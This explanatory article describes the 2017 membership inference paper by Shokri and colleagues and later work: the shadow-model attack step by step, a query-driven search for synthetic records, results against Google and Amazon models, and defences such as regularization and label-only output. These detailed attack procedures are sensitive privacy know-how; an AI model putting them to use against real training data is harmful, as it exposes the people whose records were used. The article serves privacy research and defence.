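# "Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" (Shokri, Stronati, Song and Shmatikov, 2017)

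## The question the paper asked

In the 2017 computer-security paper "Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models", Reza Shokri, Marco Stronati, Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov asked whether an outsider, given one person's record and a trained machine-learning model, can tell if that record was in the model's training data. They call this membership inference, and they showed that an outsider who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can often do it. They attacked their own models and models built by Google's and Amazon's commercial cloud services. Against one Google-built model, 93.5 percent of the records the attack identified as training data were training data, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Against some other models, the attack did hardly better than guessing.

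Shokri, Stronati and Shmatikov posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv in October 2016, and Song joined as an author in the March 2017 revision. They presented the paper that May at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Jose, in the opening session, which covered privacy and learning (IEEE, 2017). The bibliography dblp lists it first in the proceedings (*38th SP 2017*). A Google Research Award funded part of the research. In July 2018 the paper won one of that year's two Caspar Bowden Awards for privacy research, given by the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. Shokri, by then at the National University of Singapore, called the finding "a shockingly low level of data privacy" (NUS Computing, *Assistant Professor Reza Shokri wins prestigious award for privacy research*, 2018).

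### Classifiers, overfitting and how to score the attack

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes. In *Capabilities of Google's Prediction API for Building Practical Machine-Learning Based Applications*, Thandu (2017) built one that sorts tweets by mood, using the Google service that Shokri and colleagues attacked. Thandu uploaded tweets already labeled "negative" or "positive", and the service built a model from these training data. When Thandu sent the model a line from someone worried about that day's game, it returned probabilities of 0.696 for negative and 0.304 for positive. A list of probabilities like this, one per class, is called a prediction vector, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

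To learn how good the model is, its owner needs test data, which are labelled tweets from the same source that were not used in training. Suppose the model gets 99 of every 100 training tweets right but only 75 of every 100 test tweets (invented figures). It has overfitted, which means that it fits its training data better than new data from the same population, and its train-test gap is 24 percentage points. This is a defect for the owner, who needs the model to label new tweets, but it can help an outsider work out which tweets were in the training data. If the model tends to give 0.98 to training tweets and 0.70 to new ones, a very confident answer is evidence that a tweet was in the training data, though not proof, because some new tweets are easy and will also get 0.98. Shokri and colleagues learn to tell training tweets from new ones by training imitations of the target model, called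 shadow models, whose training data they know.

Three numbers measure how well such an attack does. For example, an attack tested on 100 members (records in the training data) and 100 non-members might label 90 of the 200 as members, 72 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of records called members that are members: 72 of 90, or 0.80.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of members that the attack finds: 72 of 100, or 0.72.
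- The false-positive rate is the share of non-members wrongly called members: 18 of 100, or 0.18.

Shokri and colleagues report precision and recall. They always test equal numbers of members and non-members, so a reader can work out the false-positive rate as recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Because of the even split, flipping a coin for each record gives a precision of about 0.5. Calling every record a member gives the same precision and a recall of 1, so high recall means little by itself. If only one record in a hundred were a member, either method would have a precision of about 0.01.

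### What counts as a breach

Knowing that a person's record was in a training set can reveal private information about them. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a patient whose clinical record helped train a model associated with a disease, such as one doctors use to choose the dose of a medicine. If the training data came only from people with the disease, anyone who learns that the patient's record was included also learns the diagnosis.

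The attacker already has a patient's record and learns only whether it was in the model's training data. That answer harms the patient only if membership implies something the record leaves out. If the record already lists the diagnosis, a "yes" adds little. The authors also propose that owners run the attack on their own models to measure leakage, since a successful attack on a known record is a sign that the model is leaking information about individuals.

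It is hard to define a leak, because any useful model lets people learn things about a person that they could not have learned without it. Shokri and colleagues make this point, citing a proof by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor. Suppose that training uncovers a strong correlation between a visible trait and a genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone who knows of the correlation can then look at a stranger and infer something about the stranger's genome, even if the stranger refused to give data to any study. The correlation is a scientific fact about the population, and the model is meant to find such facts.

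The paper measures what a model reveals about the people whose data trained it, beyond what it reveals about anyone else in the same population. This difference is the extra risk people take on when they let someone train a model on their data. A similar comparison underlies differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes what training produces. The definition gives researchers something they can measure, but it leaves out some real harms. For example, an insurer could use a correlation learned from the model against someone whose data was not used in training, and a membership test would not detect that harm.

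The same definition separates membership inference from model inversion, an attack that Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues had described in 2014 and 2015. Model inversion uses a model's output to infer hidden features of the input. In Fredrikson's medical example, the model recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the attack inferred a patient's genetic markers from the dose and other details. Shokri and colleagues object that the attack works almost equally well on patients who were never in the training data. It was about 4 percent more accurate for members, but an attacker would have to know who the members were to notice the difference.

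Model inversion had also produced recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, which looks much more like recovering training data. Shokri et al. respond that each class in that model was one person. The attack produces something like an average of a class, and an average of photographs of one person still resembles that person. To check, they ran model inversion on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs. The resulting images were smears that no human could recognise, and none matched a training photograph. Model inversion can therefore at best describe a class and cannot show whether a specific record was in the training data.

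### The forerunner in genetics

Geneticists had studied the membership question nine years earlier, without machine learning. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) wanted to determine whether one person's DNA was present in a mixture from many people, a problem in forensics. They used SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each position, they compared the person's value (0, 0.5 or 1, for zero, one or two copies of a variant) with the variant's frequency in the mixture and in a similar reference population.

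Suppose the person has a value of 1, the reference frequency is 0.300 and the mixture's is 0.305. The person is 0.700 away from the reference and 0.695 away from the mixture, so they are closer to the mixture by 0.005 at this position. One such difference is worthless as evidence, but tens of thousands added together can be close to conclusive. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, Homer and colleagues identified everyone who was present and nobody who was absent. They also succeeded when each person supplied only 0.15 to 0.25 percent of the DNA. The test did make errors with relatives in mixtures of just two people, where a parent's genotype could give a positive result when only the child's DNA was present.

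Studies that search the genome for causes of disease routinely published these frequencies, pooled over all participants, partly to hide the individuals. Homer and colleagues concluded at the end of their paper that pooling did not fully hide them. On August 25, 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took such files off the public part of its databases, and researchers then had to apply for access. In a fact sheet three days later, NIH (2008) explained that an attacker would first need a dense genetic profile of the person, at least 10,000 SNPs, and would learn only that the profile belonged to, say, the disease group or the comparison group. In Shokri and colleagues' patient example, the attacker likewise starts with the record and learns the diagnosis.

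The restriction lasted ten years, until the agency reopened most of the data in November 2018. Particularly sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits, kept extra protection. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, knew of no case of anyone matching a person to a study this way, except in research meant to show that it could happen. The lack of known cases is some reason for calm about membership attacks in general, although an attacker who succeeds has no reason to announce it.

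Shokri and colleagues knew far less about their target. A published frequency is an average, so anyone can work out how one more person would shift it. An outsider has no such formula for a trained classifier. The attacker sees a prediction vector but doesn't know how it was calculated, let alone how one training record among 10,000 would have changed it. Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues had earlier extracted information about training data from trained models, but they needed the model's internal parameters and recovered general properties, such as whether the data included records of a particular race. Shokri and colleagues tried to determine whether specific records were in the training data, without access to the model's parameters.

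### The services and the attacker

In 2016 this kind of outside access was an ordinary commercial product. Under machine learning as a service, a customer uploaded data, the provider trained a model on it, and the customer's apps or users queried the model over the internet. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues compared five such services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Google and Amazon allowed only black-box access, meaning that even the customer who supplied the data could not download or inspect the model. Both returned probabilities along with the predicted label. Google also let customers sell access to their models for at least 50 cents per 1,000 queries, so a stranger could pay to become a legitimate user.

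Google Prediction API tried several models with different settings and kept the best one, as Thandu describes. Customers could not choose among the models or tune them, and Google did not disclose the training algorithm. Amazon ML let customers control a few settings, including the maximum number of passes over the training data (ten by default) and the amount of regularization, a penalty on large parameters that discourages overfitting. Shokri and colleagues complain that neither company warned its customers about what an overfitted model could reveal.

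They also write that they did not know what type of model either service built. No one outside Google knew what type its service built, but Tramèr and colleagues had already identified Amazon's as logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the totals into probabilities. Amazon specifies the multi-class version in *Learning Algorithm*, a page of the AWS service's manual. The attack does not use this knowledge, so the Amazon results remain valid, but only the Google experiments test the attack on a commercial model of unknown structure.

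Nobody can now repeat those experiments on the original service, because Google shut down the Prediction API on April 30, 2018. Amazon no longer updates Amazon ML or accepts new users for it. In *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, AWS directs developers to a successor, SageMaker AI.

Shokri and colleagues assume an attacker who has the complete record in question, including its correct class, and can send the target model any input and read the full prediction vector. The attacker also knows the format of the inputs and the range of values each can take. In addition, the attacker either knows the model's type, architecture and training algorithm, or can use the service that trained it. For a cloud model, the second condition is easy to meet, because anyone could open an account with Google or Amazon.

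The attacker may also know something about the population behind the training data, perhaps from a separate sample of similar people or from general statistics such as how common each feature is. The authors also try the attack without this knowledge. To simplify, they assume the attacker can query the model directly. This favours the attacker, because many models are reached through an app that may pass on only part of a prediction or turn it into something else.

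## How the shadow-model attack works

To recognise members by their prediction vectors, an attacker needs example vectors from known members and known non-members. The target model's owner keeps secret which records are members, so Shokri and colleagues take the examples from shadow models. They assume that models behave alike if the same service trained them on similar data, and their experiments support this. A rule that separates members from non-members in the shadow models should then also work on the target.

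### From shadow models to an answer

The attack has six steps.

1. Obtain data that resemble the target's training data and have the same format.
2. Train several shadow models on samples of these data, with the service or algorithm that trained the target.
3. Query each shadow model with all of its own training records, and with an equal number of records left out of its training.
4. For each query, store the record's correct class (its true label), the prediction vector, and the word "in" or "out".
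5. Sort the stored vectors by true label, and train a separate attack model for each class. It takes a prediction vector and estimates the probability that the record was "in".
6. Send the record in question to the target once, and give the resulting vector to the attack model for that record's class.

In one experiment, the target model sorted shoppers into 100 purchase styles and was trained on 10,000 records. Shokri and colleagues trained 20 shadow models, each with 10,000 "in" records and 10,000 "out" records. This produced 400,000 labelled vectors, or about 4,000 on average for each of the 100 attack models. The dataset had only 197,324 records, and 20,000 of them were used to train and test the target, so many shoppers must have appeared in several shadow models' data, perhaps as a member of one model's training set and a non-member of another's.

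The shadow models' training data never overlapped with the target model's. This is the worst case for the attacker, since the attack would work better if the shadow data included some of the target's training records.

Once the attacker has the labelled vectors, the remaining task is ordinary two-class classification, and any learning method will do. Shokri and colleagues mostly used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They also built working attack models with Google's Prediction API.

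### Why the true label matters

The attack model needs the true label as well as the prediction vector, because the same vector can be evidence for or against membership. Suppose an image classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.97 for "frog". If the picture shows a frog, the high confidence is evidence that the picture was in the training data. If it shows a truck, the classifier has made a confident mistake, which is much more likely with a new picture than with one from the training set.

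In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) measured how much knowing a record's true label helps an attack. They started with an attack based on entropy, which is low when a prediction vector puts nearly all its probability on one class. Entropy is zero for any fully confident prediction, right or wrong. On a model trained with Texas hospital records, the entropy attack classified 60.2 percent of records correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they changed the formula so that confidence in a wrong class counted against membership, the figure rose to 67.7 percent.

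A separate attack model for each class helps because some classes are harder than others. Suppose that in an easy class, members typically get a probability of 0.99 for the correct class and non-members get 0.95, while in a hard class the figures are 0.80 and 0.40. A single cut-off of 0.90 would label everyone in the easy class a member and everyone in the hard class a non-member. Cut-offs of 0.97 for the easy class and 0.60 for the hard class would separate members from non-members well in both. Song and Mittal's simpler attacks use cut-offs like these instead of a trained neural network, and setting a different one for each class raised their accuracy on the Texas models by about 1 to 4 percentage points.

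### Three substitutes for real data

The attack is easiest when the attacker has a separate sample of real records from the same population. Shokri and colleagues also tried synthetic records generated by querying the target model, synthetic records generated from published statistics, and real records containing errors.

An attacker who knows only the format of the records can use the target model to find out what its training data look like. If the target confidently assigns a record to a class, the record probably resembles the training records of that class. The paper's Algorithm 1 looks for such records by hill climbing, which means it makes random changes to a record and keeps those that do not lower the target's confidence in the class. In the shopping data, each record has 600 features, each showing whether the shopper bought a particular product (1) or not (0). The algorithm creates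 a synthetic shopper for one of the 100 classes as follows.

1. Set all 600 features at random, query the target, and note the probability it gives for the chosen class.
2. Flip *k* randomly chosen features, starting with *k* = 128, and query the target again. If the probability for the class has not fallen, keep the new record. Otherwise go back to the last one kept.
3. After ten rejections in a row, halve *k*, but never go below 4. The search thus begins with large jumps and ends with small adjustments.
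4. When the chosen class is the most probable one and its probability is above 0.2, add the record to the synthetic dataset with a chance equal to that probability. If the draw fails, continue the search.

A threshold of 0.2 is 20 times the 0.01 that each class would get if a model spread its probability evenly over 100 classes. The finished records had an average confidence of 0.24, just above the threshold.

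Shokri and colleagues generated 30,000 records at an average of 156 queries each, or about 4.7 million queries in total. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the search would have cost about $2,340. A provider might also notice so many queries and block them. With the other two substitutes, the attacker needs to query the target only once for each record being tested.

The search selects for confidence and produces both the "in" and the "out" records, so the target model classifies both with fairly high confidence. The attack model therefore can't just learn to recognise confident predictions. It has to learn how a shadow model's outputs differ between similar records that were and were not in that shadow model's training data.

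If the attacker knows how common each feature is in the population, they can generate synthetic records without a search. For a product that 12 percent of shoppers buy, the attacker gives each synthetic shopper a 12 percent chance of having bought it, and uses the matching purchase rate for each of the other 599 products. This reproduces the popularity of every product but loses the connections between products, such as a tendency to buy nappies and baby food together. Shokri and colleagues generated 187,300 synthetic shoppers this way.

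The table compares these two methods with the use of real data, for attacks on the Google-built shopping model. The paper gives the precision and recall, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members and the share of non-members that the attack classifies correctly.

| Shadow data | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
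|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Synthetic, from feature statistics | 0.795 | 0.991 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic, from the target model | 0.896 | 0.526 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

In their introduction, Shokri and colleagues write that the attack is 90 percent accurate against Google-trained models even without prior knowledge of the data. That figure is the precision (0.896) of the attack that used data from the target model. This attack missed 47 percent of the members, and its balanced accuracy was only about 73 percent, compared with 87 percent for the attack that used synthetic data from feature statistics. An attacker who cares most about avoiding false alarms might still prefer the first attack, which wrongly flagged 6 percent of non-members instead of 26 percent. The comparison is not quite even, because the attack with data from the target model used 8 shadow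 models and the other two attacks used 20.

To test the attack with noisy real data, Shokri and colleagues used records of the places people had visited in Bangkok and randomly altered some of the features in the shadow models' training data. With clean data, the attack on a Google-built model had a precision of 0.678 and a recall of 0.98. It performed almost as well with noise in 10 percent of the features, with a precision of 0.666 and a recall of 0.99. With 20 percent noise, recall was 1.00, but precision fell to 0.613 and the attack wrongly labeled about 63 percent of non-members as members, up from 47 percent with clean data.

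Shokri and colleagues warn that searching for records with the target's help may fail for high-resolution images, because there are so many possible images that random changes are unlikely to produce one the target classifies confidently. The search also failed for a few classes of shoppers, where the attack's precision was below 0.1, far worse than guessing. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6 percent of the target's training data, and some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. The target had too few examples to classify these shoppers confidently, so the search could not find realistic records for them.

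### How much of this the attacker needs

*ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) removed the attack's requirements one at a time. It first used only one shadow model, and one attack model for all classes. The attack model receives the three highest probabilities in the prediction vector, in descending order, so it has no information about the true label or which classes the probabilities belong to.

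On CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, this attack had a precision and recall of 0.95. When they ran the original method with 10 shadow models and 100 attack models, its precision was 0.95 and its recall was 0.94. Results on their other datasets were generally similar, and raising the number of shadow models from one to ten made no significant difference on the four datasets where they tried it.

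This suggests that the true label and the separate attack models are useful but not essential. But CIFAR-100 is a poor test of their value, because the target model was 78 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data, and even a crude attack can do well with a gap that wide. Song and Mittal found a benefit on the Texas model, which had a gap of about 29 points.

Salem and colleagues also attacked models built by Google's service. On the shopping data with 100 classes, their attack had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.89, lower than the 0.935 and 0.994 in the original paper. But they trained the target model on about 49,000 records instead of 10,000, using a quarter of the dataset, and a model with more training data tends to overfit less. On the Bangkok data, their attack had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.86, compared with 0.678 and 0.98 in the original.

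Next, they dropped the assumption that the attacker can copy the target's design. If the attacker knew that the target was a neural network but got its settings wrong, precision fell only a little. On the shopping data, it fell from 0.89 to 0.86 when they halved settings such as the number of hidden units, and to 0.82 when they doubled them. Using the wrong type of model gave results that they call "not very promising". So they trained a neural network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a logistic regression on the same data, and pooled the outputs of all three to train the attack model. Against a neural network or a logistic regression, this worked about as well as knowing the type. Against a random forest, precision fell from 1.0 to 0.94.

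Shadow models of a different type from the target model do not always make the attack much less accurate. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) reports attacks on a decision tree trained on shopping data with 20 classes. The attack was 89 percent accurate when the shadow models were also decision trees, 87 percent when they used a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a record by its most similar training records, and 72 percent when they used logistic regression.

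*ML-Leaks* showed that the attack can work even when the shadow model is trained on a different kind of data from the target. An attack model that had learned from a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts identified the images used to train a CIFAR-100 classifier with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. On Google's service, a shadow model trained on the Bangkok data was used to attack the shopping model with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78. Such a shadow model only shows how overfitting affects the top three probabilities, without imitating the target. That pattern can be much the same for text and photographs, but the transfer does not always work. It failed, for example, between handwritten digits and shopping data with 10 classes.

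For an attacker with no data from the right population, this takes far less effort than making millions of queries. Salem and colleagues add that Algorithm 1 is practical only for features with two values, which they confirmed with Shokri and colleagues. The algorithm as written can handle other features by drawing new values for them, but the published test used only the shopping data.

Finally, they tested an attack that uses no shadow models. The attacker sends random inputs to the target, notes the highest probability in each answer, and sets a cut-off that only the top 10 percent of these probabilities exceed. A record counts as a member if its highest probability is above the cut-off. This worked well on several datasets, including CIFAR-100, but poorly on the shopping data with 10 classes. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) had already described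 a similarly simple attack, which, unlike this one, needs the record's true label. It performed almost as well as the original shadow-model attack.

Borrowed data do not work for every kind of shadow-model attack. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2025) considers auditors who want to know whether a model's training data included images of child sexual abuse, which the auditors may not legally possess. To simulate this, the researchers left one group of CIFAR-100 classes at a time out of the shadow data, then tested records from that group. They used LiRA, a later attack that compares the target's confidence in a record's true label with the shadow models' confidence. Shadow models trained without a class give it a probability of practically zero, so almost any confidence from the target looks high enough to suggest membership. At a false-positive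 rate of 1 percent, LiRA found only 1.4 percent of the members, while guessing would find 1 percent. The attack in *ML-Leaks* avoids this problem because it ignores which class each probability belongs to.

### How many shadow models, and how much luck

Shokri and colleagues write that more shadow models make the attack more accurate, and they used between 10 and 100 depending on the dataset. Salem and colleagues found that one was enough. The number needed depends on how the attack uses them. A single shadow model supplies thousands of labelled vectors, which may be enough to train an attack model that applies the same rule to every record. LiRA runs a separate test for each record, and each shadow model adds only one observation to that test, so it needs more of them.

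Shadow-model attacks can require hundreds of shadow models. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that the recommended number for LiRA is 256, and that one run on CIFAR-10 can take about six days on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They object that ordinary shadow training ignores the target model's outputs. Their own attack first trains each imitative model to reproduce the target's prediction vectors, and they report better results with less than 5 percent of the computation.

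Copying shadow models to save computation does not work as well as training new ones. In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025) doubled their collection by randomly deleting some of the connections in a copy of each model, but the resulting attacks were disappointing. Some altered copies no longer behaved like the target, and others were too similar to the existing models to add much information. In a separate test, the attack worked best when every shadow model had its own sample of training records.

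The choice of samples also affects which people the attack identifies. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the original attack and several later ones on the same targets with the same data, changing only the random choices. They scored agreement between two runs as the number of members that both found, divided by the number that at least one found. Two runs that each find 100 members, with 50 in common, would score 0.33. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, attacks that involve random choices scored below 0.4 on average. The original attack was consistently among the less stable ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the use of shadow models whose training sets did not overlap. Keeping the shadow models fixed and retraining only the attack models raised agreement by just 8 to 12 percent, so the attack models' own training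 also produced much of the disagreement.

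## What the models leaked, and which defences helped

### The data and the results

Shokri and colleagues built their target models from public datasets. The shopping records cover a year of purchases, and a clustering algorithm sorted the shoppers into purchase styles, in separate versions with 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes. The Bangkok records come from Foursquare, a social network whose users check in at the places they visit, and clustering again supplied the classes, 30 in this case. The other datasets are:

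- Texas hospital stays: 67,330 discharge records, with details such as diagnosis, cause of injury and age. The model predicts which of 100 common procedures the patient had.
- Adult: 48,842 US census records. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- MNIST: 70,000 images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: the collections of small photographs described earlier.

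Google's service trained models on every dataset except the photographs, using 10,000 records for each model and fewer for the Bangkok data. A useful baseline for the attack on these models is to call a record a member whenever the target classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the baseline's precision is the training accuracy divided by the sum of the training and test accuracies. The last column below gives this precision, calculated from the paper's figures.

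| Google-trained model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision | Precision of trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| MNIST | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| Bangkok locations | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 | 0.598 |
| Shopping, 2 classes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Shopping, 10 classes | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 | 0.536 |
| Shopping, 20 classes | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 | 0.561 |
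| Shopping, 50 classes | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 | 0.591 |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 | 0.603 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 | 0.564 |

On Adult, MNIST and the two-class shopping task, the attack did little better than random guessing, and the trivial rule performed equally well. On the 100-class shopping task, both methods found nearly every member, but the trivial rule wrongly flagged about 66 percent of non-members, compared with about 7 percent for the attack. The attack must therefore have used the probabilities, not just whether the model's prediction was correct.

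The attack's precision on the hospital data was 0.657 overall, but it was above 0.7 for half of the 100 procedures and above 0.85 for more than 20 of them. The paper's introduction describes the result as "over 70% accuracy".

Shokri and colleagues trained their own neural networks on the photographs, using training sets of different sizes. As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 2,500 to 15,000 images, the attack's median precision across classes fell from 0.78 to 0.71. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 1 to 0.97 as the set grew from 4,600 to 29,540 images. Recall was almost 1 throughout. But even with the largest training sets, the networks correctly labelled only 60 percent of new CIFAR-10 images and 20 percent of new CIFAR-100 images. At those accuracies, the trivial rule could have a precision of up to 0.63 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on CIFAR-100.

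### Does overfitting explain the leakage?

In the table, models with a wider train-test gap generally leaked more, and Shokri and colleagues found the same pattern among the classes of a single model. But the gap alone does not determine how much a model leaks. The Bangkok model's gap of 0.33 lies between those of the 50-class and 100-class shopping models, yet the attack's precision was 0.678 on Bangkok, compared with 0.860 and 0.935 on the shopping models. The hospital model leaked more than the 20-class shopping model despite having a smaller gap (0.15 against 0.22).

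The paper's own evidence on this point comes from training different kinds of model on the same 100-class shopping data.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Train-test gap | Median attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.343 | 0.94 |
| Amazon, default settings | 0.941 | 0.468 | 0.473 | 0.74 |
| Amazon, 100 passes and stronger regularization | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.84 |

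The Google model leaked the most. Shokri and colleagues note that it was less overfitted than one of the Amazon models, and judging by the gap between training and test accuracy, it was less overfitted than both. It also leaked more than the researchers' own neural network, which had the smallest gap, with a training accuracy of 0.830 and a test accuracy of 0.670. They conclude that a model's type and structure also matter, because some models retain more information about their training data than others. Because the Google model's type is unknown, comparing it with Amazon's logistic regression cannot show which of its features made it leak.

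The 94 and 74 percent in this table are median precisions across the 100 classes, although the introduction describes them as median "accuracy". Accuracy would be higher, because with a recall near 1, a precision of 0.74 means that the attack classifies about 82 percent of records correctly.

Shokri and colleagues also attribute the leakage to the number of classes. A model with more classes gives the attacker more numbers to study, and it has to extract more distinctive features from its training data to tell the classes apart. With two classes, as in Adult, the probabilities add up to one, so the attacker effectively gets a single number. This explanation is plausible, but the shopping results cannot confirm it, because two other things change as the number of classes rises from 2 to 100. The gap between training and test accuracy widens at every step, from 0.015 to 0.34, and the average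 number of training records per class falls from 5,000 to 100. Either change could also be responsible for the extra leakage.

In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) varied the number of classes and the number of examples per class separately. They took image models already trained on a large public collection, retrained only the last layer on new data, and attacked the results with LiRA. More examples per class clearly reduced leakage. In their simplified mathematical model, four times as many examples halve the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, and the experimental results were close to this. For the single most vulnerable record, halving the difference would take about 13 times as many examples. More classes increased leakage, but the trend was less clear. The formula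 also underestimated leakage from models trained from scratch, like those Shokri and colleagues attacked. The study therefore supports Shokri and colleagues' account of the classes but does not prove it for their models.

### Overfitting is sufficient but not necessary

Yeom and colleagues formalise this relationship by defining an attack's membership advantage as its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The trivial rule flags every record the model classifies correctly, so its true-positive rate is the training accuracy, its false-positive rate is the test accuracy, and its advantage is exactly the gap between them. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for a classifier to leak membership to an attacker who knows the true labels.

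To show that overfitting is not necessary for membership inference, they altered the training algorithm to use secret keys shared with the attacker. For each training record, the algorithm uses each key to produce a random-looking input with a random-looking label, and adds these to the training data. To test a record, the attacker uses the keys to compute the same inputs, sends them to the model, and checks whether it returns the expected labels. With three keys and ten classes, a non-member would pass by chance about one time in a thousand.

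The method worked on image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With large enough networks, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9, and the models lost only 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy. The attacker could identify almost every training-set member from the larger MNIST models, even though their train-test gap was below 0.02.

This proves that good performance on new data does not guarantee that a model is private. The danger is real, because customers who use a provider's closed training software can't check what it adds. But this is weak evidence about ordinary models. The altered models memorised the extra inputs, and the gap stayed small only because normal tests don't include such inputs. For honest training, the evidence has to come from experiments. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*,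 attacked more than 1,000 models and confirmed that better generalisation reduces leakage. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) examines training records that remain vulnerable even in models that are not overfitted.

Yeom and colleagues also tried an attack that takes one query and no shadow models. It uses the loss, a measure of error that is low when the model gives the true label a high probability. The attack classifies a record as a member if its loss is below the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. Its precision was 0.505 on MNIST, against 0.517 for the attack by Shokri and colleagues; 0.694 on CIFAR-10, against 0.72 to 0.74; and 0.874 on CIFAR-100, against more than 0.99. Both attacks had a recall above 0.99.

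Yeom and colleagues describe their attack's precision as only slightly lower than the shadow-model attack's, which is fair for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, their precision of 0.874 means wrongly flagging about 14 percent of non-members as members, whereas the shadow-model attack flagged about 1 percent or fewer. An attacker with almost no resources can therefore exploit much of the leakage, but shadow models can still greatly reduce false alarms.

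### The defences in the original paper

Shokri and colleagues tested defences on neural networks trained on the shopping and hospital datasets, each with 100 classes. Some defences change only what the model returns. The owner can show just the most probable classes, round the probabilities, or return only the predicted label. The owner can also divide the model's internal scores by a fixed number, called the "temperature", before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even but keeps their order.

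L2 regularization instead changes the training by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. A factor, lambda, sets the penalty's strength. In the table, attack accuracy is the share of all tested records that the attack classifies correctly, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Defence | Shopping: test accuracy | Shopping: attack accuracy | Hospital: test accuracy | Hospital: attack accuracy |
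|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Top three classes | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Top class with its probability | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Rounding to one digit | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Temperature of 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Label only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| L2, lambda 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| L2, lambda 0.01 (shopping) or 0.005 (hospital) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

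Hiding most of the prediction vector did little to stop the attack. On the purchase data, the attack was still 89 percent accurate when the model returned only the top class and its probability, and equally accurate when the model returned every class's probability rounded to one digit. Raising the softmax temperature, which makes the probabilities more even, helped somewhat more, but an attacker who knows the temperature can in principle undo this by raising each probability to the power of the temperature and rescaling the results to sum to one.

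Regularization was the only defence that also improved the model. At a lambda of 0.001, test accuracy on the shopper data rose from 0.66 to 0.72 and attack accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.77. Shokri and colleagues take this as a sign that privacy and accuracy need not conflict, because overfitting damages both. But an attack that is right 77 percent of the time is still a serious leak, and the settings that brought the attack close to random guessing lowered test accuracy by 3 points on the shopper data and 20 on hospital records.

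Reducing overfitting can make some attacks more accurate. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on slightly shifted copies of each image. Test accuracy rose from 49.7 to 58.7 percent and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed, but an attack that queried the model with shifted copies became more accurate, because the model had learned those copies too.

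### Attacks that see only the label

Returning only the label looks like the best of the simple defences. On the shopper data, it reduced the attack's accuracy to 0.66, about the same as the 0.67 that the trivial rule would score on a network with perfect training accuracy. On hospital records, the attack's precision was 0.67, slightly above the trivial rule's maximum of 0.65. Shokri and colleagues explain that the model's mistakes also help the attack, because the model assigns members and non-members to different wrong classes.

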